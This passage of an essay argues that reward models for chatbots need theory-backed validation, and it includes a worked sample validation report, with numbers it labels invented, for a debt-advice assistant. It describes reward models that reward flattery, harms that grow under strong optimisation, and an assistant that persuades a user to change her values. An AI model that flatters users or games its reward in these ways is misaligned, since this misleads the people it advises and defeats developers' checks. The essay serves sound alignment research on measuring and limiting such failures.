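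In *Is Construct Validation Valid?* (2016), the philosophers Anna Alexandrova and Daniel Haybron argue that wellbeing researchers often neglect theory when they use construct validation. Researchers show that answers to a questionnaire correlate with each other and with other measures as expected, and treat this as enough without seriously asking what wellbeing is. Correlations alone can't justify skipping that question. Reward scores, thumbs-up clicks, votes and repeat visits to a chatbot might all correlate because they reflect how pleasant the chatbot is to use.

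Defenders can reply that this is a fault in the practice, not the method, and Alexandrova and Haybron largely agree. Cronbach and Meehl wanted a theory and experiments as well as correlations. Psychologists also check that a measure does not correlate with things it should be unrelated to. The compliment test is a check of this kind, and a reward model that merely reflected pleasantness would probably fail it.

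The reply is sound, but it depends heavily on the theory. If a measure scored adapted colostomy patients as highly as healthy people, that would count in its favour if a good life is just a pleasant one, but against it if a good life also depends on what people can do. Developers therefore have to choose a theory first and state it. Supporters of either theory can still agree that a false interest rate should lower the score.

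### What a validation statement can claim

Evidence can therefore count against an inferred reward more easily than it can establish one. Suppose developers think a reward model is equally likely to be sound or flawed. A sound one would pass a certain check 95 per cent of the time. A flawed one would pass 70 per cent of the time, because it gets most ordinary cases right too. Then the probability that the reward model is sound is

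after a pass: 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70) = 58 per cent

after a failure: 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.30) = 14 per cent

Ten passes would raise it to about 95 per cent if the checks were independent, but ten checks that miss the same problems provide little more evidence than one. A failure isn't conclusive either, since the check may be faulty, but unlike a pass, it gives developers something to investigate.

A claim about a reward model should include which proxy the model predicts, such as votes or later ratings, for which people and questions, the time between the advice and the measurement, and the strength of optimisation. The choice of questions matters because Wen and colleagues found that accuracy on one set could be a weaker guide to a chatbot's performance on another. Optimisation strength matters because a reward model that improves answers at d = 1 may make them much worse at d = 15.

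At least one check should use a measure whose standard the system can't influence, like deaths in CAST or, more or less, England's hospital readmission records.

Here is how developers might report on an assistant that gives advice about household debt. All the numbers are invented.

1. We tested the reward model on 5,000 new pairs of answers with UK adults who had asked for help with debt, and it predicted which answer they would prefer on first reading 74 per cent of the time.
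2. When the assistant writes 16 drafts and sends the one with the highest score, users prefer it to a random draft 66 per cent of the time. We have not tested stronger optimisation.
3. Inserting a false figure lowered the score of 92 per cent of answers, but adding a compliment raised the score of 61 per cent, so the reward model partly rewards flattery.
4. We randomly assigned 6,000 people to receive the highest-scoring of 16 drafts or a single draft. Over the next year, credit records showed missed payments for 21 per cent of the first group and 24 per cent of the second, a difference of 3 percentage points (95 per cent interval 0.9 to 5.1).
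5. After six months, 1,900 of the 3,000 people in the first group answered a survey, and 58 per cent of them were glad they had followed the advice. Counting those who did not answer, the figure for the whole group could be anywhere from 37 to 73 per cent.
6. *(Unsupported)* The reward model therefore measures what is good for the people we advise.

The fourth sentence is the strongest, because it reports a randomised comparison on a measure that the assistant can't improve through flattery. It supports the claim that choosing drafts by this score reduced missed payments among these people within a year, but it doesn't support the sixth sentence. Some people might have kept up their payments by skipping meals or delaying dental treatment, and others might have preferred to miss a payment and attend a sister's wedding abroad. Researchers could count the meals and dental visits in a longer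 trial, but those counts wouldn't establish how much the wedding was worth.

The developers could replace the sixth sentence with one that the evidence supports: "We do not know whether the advice made people's lives better overall." They would also need new evidence before using the same reward model for reinforcement learning, for advice about careers, or for users in another country.

### Using a reward that nobody can confirm

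Developers can use a reward model without believing the sixth sentence, as long as they limit the harm if it is false. One way is to optimise only lightly, for example by picking the highest-scoring of 16 drafts, which can't make any answer more than 16 times as likely. If one draft in 10,000 contains a harmful suggestion that the reward model overrates, at most 0.16 per cent of users will receive it. Long training has no such limit, as the jump from 3.1 to 37.7 per cent in the trivia test suggests.

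The limit protects only against rare errors. If half of all drafts flatter the user and the reward model scores flattery highly, the highest-scoring of 16 drafts will almost always be flattering. The limit also restricts how much a sound reward model can improve the advice. Aouad and colleagues make the same point about setting the allowed divergence too low. How much improvement to give up depends on how bad an undetected error would be, which is another value judgment people can disagree about.

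The other way is to keep the consequences reversible. The debt assistant might draft a repayment plan that the user can cancel, but leave the decision to sell a house to the user and a human adviser. If the reward model is wrong about repayment plans, the loss is a few months of bad payments. This works only if somebody notices the error and still wants to undo it. The woman whose assistant persuaded her to love the city could move back to the village, but she no longer wants to. Developers should therefore treat advice that changes what people value as hard to reverse, even when every practical step can be undone.
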